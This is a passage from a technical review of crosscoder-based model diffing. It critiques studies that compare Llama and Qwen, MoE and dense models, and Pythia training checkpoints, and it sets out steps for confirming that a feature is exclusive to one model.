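Newer studies vary in how far they apply these lessons. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of training models on human preferences. Its crosscoders fix the number of active latents and force 6% of the dictionary to be shared. The paper also measures the angle between each latent's two decoder vectors, which detects features that keep their strength but change direction.

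Shi, Han and colleagues still use the L1 loss. They conclude from decoder norms that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changes the base model less. The L1 loss could produce part of this contrast in specialised features if supervised fine-tuning changes the strength of existing features more than reinforcement learning does. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same three models, or applying latent scaling to the existing crosscoder, would show how much of the contrast remains. Their experiments that disable or amplify selected features don't depend on decoder norms.

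## Crosscoders across architectures and training checkpoints

A crosscoder for a base model and its chat version is trained on activations that largely correspond, because fine-tuning keeps the width and tokenizer and usually most of the feature directions. Two models trained separately may differ in all three. Checkpoints from one training run have the same width and tokenizer, but their feature directions can change a great deal.

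### Different widths and tokenizers

A crosscoder can easily handle models of different widths because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (width 2,880) and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (width 4,096). They scaled both models' activations to the same median norm so that neither would dominate the loss. They also left out any activation with more than twice the median norm of its batch. This mattered most for the Qwen model, where some norms were ten times the median, especially at the first token.

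Different tokenizers take more work to handle, because one may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment algorithm extends the shorter stretch of tokens until both stretches cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, this worked on 992 of 1,000 texts, and seven of the eight failures were chats. The method discards the activations at the earlier tokens of a stretch, so it could miss a feature that is active only partway through long words.

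Crosscoders are still biased towards shared latents. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically had a Qwen decoder vector 13% as long as the Llama one. For the 500 most specific to Qwen, the Llama vector was typically 21% as long as the Qwen one.

Some designs fix in advance which latents the models can share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructs every model's activations from one common set of latent activations, so no latent is reserved for a single model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines one shared decoder with a private decoder for each model.

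### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's version is the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC). It divides the dictionary into three parts: latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B, and shared latents. The loss has one reconstruction error for each model:

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

Here x̂_A uses only the shared latents and those exclusive to A, and x̂_B uses only the shared latents and B's exclusive ones. A latent exclusive to A has no decoder vector for B, so B's error can't influence it or push it towards being shared.

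They first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts (2.5%) that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random affine map to model B's concept directions. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

Over five seeds, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer dictionary latents than concepts. All three types learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, meaning supposedly exclusive latents that matched a shared concept or no concept.

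The test was easier than comparing real models, because an affine map exactly relates the two versions of every shared concept. Real models may represent the same concept in ways that no affine map relates.

### The number of exclusive latents is a setting

The researcher chooses how many latents to reserve exclusively for each model, so that number can't measure how much two models differ and would be the same if they were identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the Llama-Qwen crosscoder's 131,072 latents for each model, or about 1,310, 3,930 or 6,550 latents.

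Counting only alive latents doesn't solve this, because the alive count also grows with the partition, even when the models stay the same. At the 5% setting, 5,929 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 5,178 of Llama's were alive, about four times as many as the whole 1% partition could hold.

In the synthetic test, a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 5% partitions would reserve 102 latents per model for 51 exclusive concepts. Even with perfect recall, at least half of those latents would be duplicates, false positives or dead.

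The Llama-Qwen results suggest that many of the exclusive latents are false positives. Both exclusive parts contain latents for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models may produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms. They also report finding "mirror features", an effect that earlier crosscoder work had described, in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

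A DFC trained on a null pair would show how many plausible-looking exclusive latents appear when the models differ only in their seed.

### What the Llama-Qwen comparison found

Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the method as a way to screen for differences. About 9,260 exclusive latents were alive and had accurate descriptions, too many to inspect by hand. Claude flagged 602 of them as possibly relevant to safety or ideology, but most of those concerned general harms rather than differences between the models. The researchers then steered with selected latents.

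One Qwen latent controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. It answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed the latent, and produced text resembling propaganda when they amplified it. Across 30 prompts on sensitive topics, amplifying the latent steadily raised Qwen's agreement with the party's positions, while the same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

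In Llama, amplifying another latent produced strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no noticeable effect. Steering Qwen in the same way did not produce these assertions.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences. The comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model is better evidence that the method can find something new, because it revealed a latent for copyright refusals that they had not anticipated. Amplifying this latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it led the model to try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

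These experiments show that the latents affect behaviour, but not that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this distinction and claim only that Qwen has a direction with no linear counterpart in Llama.

The findings were fairly repeatable. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs and the one about American superiority in four. But those runs cover three partition sizes, and only three runs share the 5% setting and differ in their seed. Of those three, the party-alignment latent appeared in all three and the American superiority latent in two.

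The matches are also loose. In one run, the latent counted as a match for party alignment responds to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, especially communist regimes.

### The exclusivity score

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken calculate a score in four steps:

1. Train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the second model's space.
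3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect didn't transfer. This score was more common among the DFC's exclusive latents than among the 500 most extreme latents for each model from an ordinary crosscoder. Many of those extreme latents scored 1. Shared latents had nearly the same distribution of scores in both crosscoders.

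This is some evidence that the DFC isolates less transferable latents, but a score of 5 is weak evidence that a particular latent is exclusive. A random sample of latents with that score includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the phrase "building materials". Both models very likely represent all of these.

A failed translation between models gives the same score as a missing feature. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language a model responds in and transferred them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between, even though the two models belong to the same family.

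The formula for the score may add to the problem. An affine map turns an activation x into Wx + b. Steering adds a vector d, and the corresponding change in the second model is

[W(x + d) + b] − [Wx + b] = Wd

The constant b cancels, and Chen and colleagues leave it out when they transfer directions, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula gives the translated vector as Wd + b. If their code also adds b, every translated vector contains the same offset, and a large one could hide the latent's effect.

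In three of the five worked examples, Qwen under strong steering repeats phrases about "the user", although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. The offset could explain this, but so could Qwen breaking down when the steering is too strong. Recalculating the scores without b would show which explanation is right.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

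A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer model of each kind, with equal numbers of active parameters per token, on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the third layer of both models.

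| Group | Relative norm | Latents | Activation density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | Higher than shared |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | Lower than shared |

They conclude that the MoE model learns fewer unique features than the dense model, and that its features are more specialised. The counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. At a relative norm of 0.7, the MoE decoder vector is 60% as long as the dense one, so a "dense-only" latent can contribute substantially to both models. At the cutoff of 0.9 used by Minder and colleagues, it is only 20% as long. The relative norms also don't form three separate groups, as they usually do for a base model and its fine-tuned version, so there is no natural place for a cutoff.

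A difference in activation scale between the two models could produce some of the same results. Chaudhari and colleagues don't describe rescaling the activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.67 times as large, a feature that was otherwise identical in both models would have a relative norm of 0.7 and count as dense-only. Larger activations would also give the dense model's errors more weight in the loss, so the dictionary could include dense-only latents that fire less often than MoE-only ones. A scale difference would fit the counts and the difference in density between the two exclusive groups, but not the finding that dense-only latents fire less often than shared ones.

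Chaudhari and colleagues introduced the designated shared latents because an ordinary crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. But decoder vectors from independently trained models normally have a low cosine, even for a feature that both models have.

Because a designated shared latent has the same vector in both models, it can't represent a feature that points along a in the dense model and b in the MoE model. Two latents can:

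| Latent | Dense decoder | MoE decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Designated shared | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Ordinary | (a − b)/2 | −(a − b)/2 |

The two latents' decoder vectors sum to a in one model and b in the other. The second latent's decoder vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of −1. Chaudhari and colleagues found some latents in the shared range with cosines near −1, which this arrangement could explain. If so, one shared feature counts as two shared latents.

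They also tuned the sparsity penalty on the designated latents. They found that the value Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had recommended, 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, gave poor reconstructions. They raised it to about 0.7 times, which also separated the model-specific latents better. The groups in the table therefore depend on a setting chosen partly because it made them clearer.

The densities give little support to the claim about specialisation. MoE-only latents fire more often than shared ones, which would more naturally suggest that they are broad than that they are specialised. The researchers leave the question of what the latents respond to for later work.

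They report results for one model of each kind, with no repeated seeds for the models or the crosscoder and no null pair, so the difference between 910 and 3,226 was found in only one pair of models with one crosscoder.

### One crosscoder or 32 separate SAEs

A crosscoder trained on several checkpoints of a model can give each latent a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for checkpoints where a model's accuracy or activations change sharply, then trains a crosscoder on the activations from those checkpoints.

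He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the idea to a model's readout, the weight matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, so a crosscoder can train on every row at 32 checkpoints without any text. This removes the choice of text as a source of differences. They centred each checkpoint's rows and scaled them by a single constant.

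Their crosscoder also avoids the problem of having one L0 for all the models. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times the length of its decoder vector for that checkpoint exceeds a threshold, so it can be active for a token at an early checkpoint and inactive for the same token at a later one.

For Pythia-160M, they compared this crosscoder with 32 SAEs, each trained on one checkpoint. All the dictionaries have 8,192 latents.

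| | One crosscoder | 32 separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.78 overall | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Active latents per row | About 204 on average | 925 to 1,150 |
| Share of latents active | 1.9% to 3.5% | 11% to 14% |

At every checkpoint, the explained variance of the two methods differs by less than 0.1. The SAEs' explained variance varies by only about 0.1 over the whole of training, so a curve that mixed the two methods could show a change from switching methods as large as the real one.

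Activation density depends far more on the method. The SAEs use about five times as large a share of their latents as the crosscoder does. Over training, the crosscoder's highest density is 1.8 times its lowest, while the ratio for the SAEs is only 1.2, so a researcher could report that density changes almost twofold or hardly at all, depending on the method. These ranges don't establish whether the methods agree on when density rises and falls.

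The SAEs are also a poor guide to sparsity here. The rows have 768 dimensions, so 925 active latents are more than enough to span the whole space.

The crosscoder's own account of training depends on its settings too. He, Shen and colleagues sorted latents by how their decoder lengths change between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, with the same sparsity penalty, the shares were:

| Dictionary size | Early, then fading | Persistent | Late |
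|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| 16,384 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| 24,576 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

In Pythia-160M, raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.8 cut the early, fading share from about 46% to 7%. Changing the seed moved the shares by only about one percentage point, so running more seeds would not have shown how much the settings matter.

The choice of checkpoints had an even larger effect. Training a new Pythia-1B crosscoder only on checkpoints from step 256 onward reduced the share of early, fading latents from 24% to 0.02%. When the earlier checkpoints were dropped only from the analysis of the original crosscoder, the share was still 25%. The latents changed because the crosscoder's training data changed, even though the language model was the same.

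The evidence that the readout changes most early in training is much stronger than the evidence for any particular share of fading or persistent features. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it did so in the neighbouring window. Measures that use no dictionary show the largest movement just before this, by step 512.

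### Confirming one proposed difference

If a crosscoder yields a latent for copyright refusals that seems exclusive to model A, the first check is to train a linear map between the two models on text that the crosscoder never used, then apply the map without its constant term to translate the latent's direction into model B. The map should also be tested on features that both models have. If it fails to transfer a third of those, its failure on the copyright latent is only weak evidence that model B lacks the feature.

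Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a similar test on the shared part of their dictionary. They took a direction for flattery in Llama, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged the matching Qwen vectors. Steering Qwen with this average produced similar flattery, even though no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction. This suggests that the shared latents are aligned across the two models, though a full test would also steer with the average of ten random shared latents.

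The researcher should then steer both models by amplifying and suppressing the direction in each, and repeat this with random directions of the same length, since strong steering in any direction can make a model incoherent. The researcher should also steer model B with a direction found in its own activations, such as the average difference between its activations on requests for copyrighted and uncopyrighted texts. If that direction controls refusals in B, then B has a mechanism that the map missed.

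The last check is to predict how both models will behave on new prompts before running either of them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) proposes that a good hypothesis about two models should predict their behaviour on unseen data, reveal something new, and be neither too narrow nor too broad. For the copyright latent, the researcher could predict that model A will refuse most of 100 new requests for song lyrics and model B will refuse few. Suppressing the latent should remove most of A's refusals of these requests without affecting its refusals of requests for weapon designs. The prompts need to be new because a search through thousands of latents will find some that fit the original examples by chance.

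The results should include separate figures for how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the model. Suppose one behaviour appears in model A on 10% of prompts and never in model B. Another appears in A on 55% of prompts and in B on the other 45%. Both differ by ten percentage points between the models, but the first always identifies A when it appears, while guessing A from the second is right only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

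A failed prediction about an early checkpoint's behaviour doesn't rule out a difference in features. He, Shen and colleagues found that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance level, because its readout had not yet learned to use that information.
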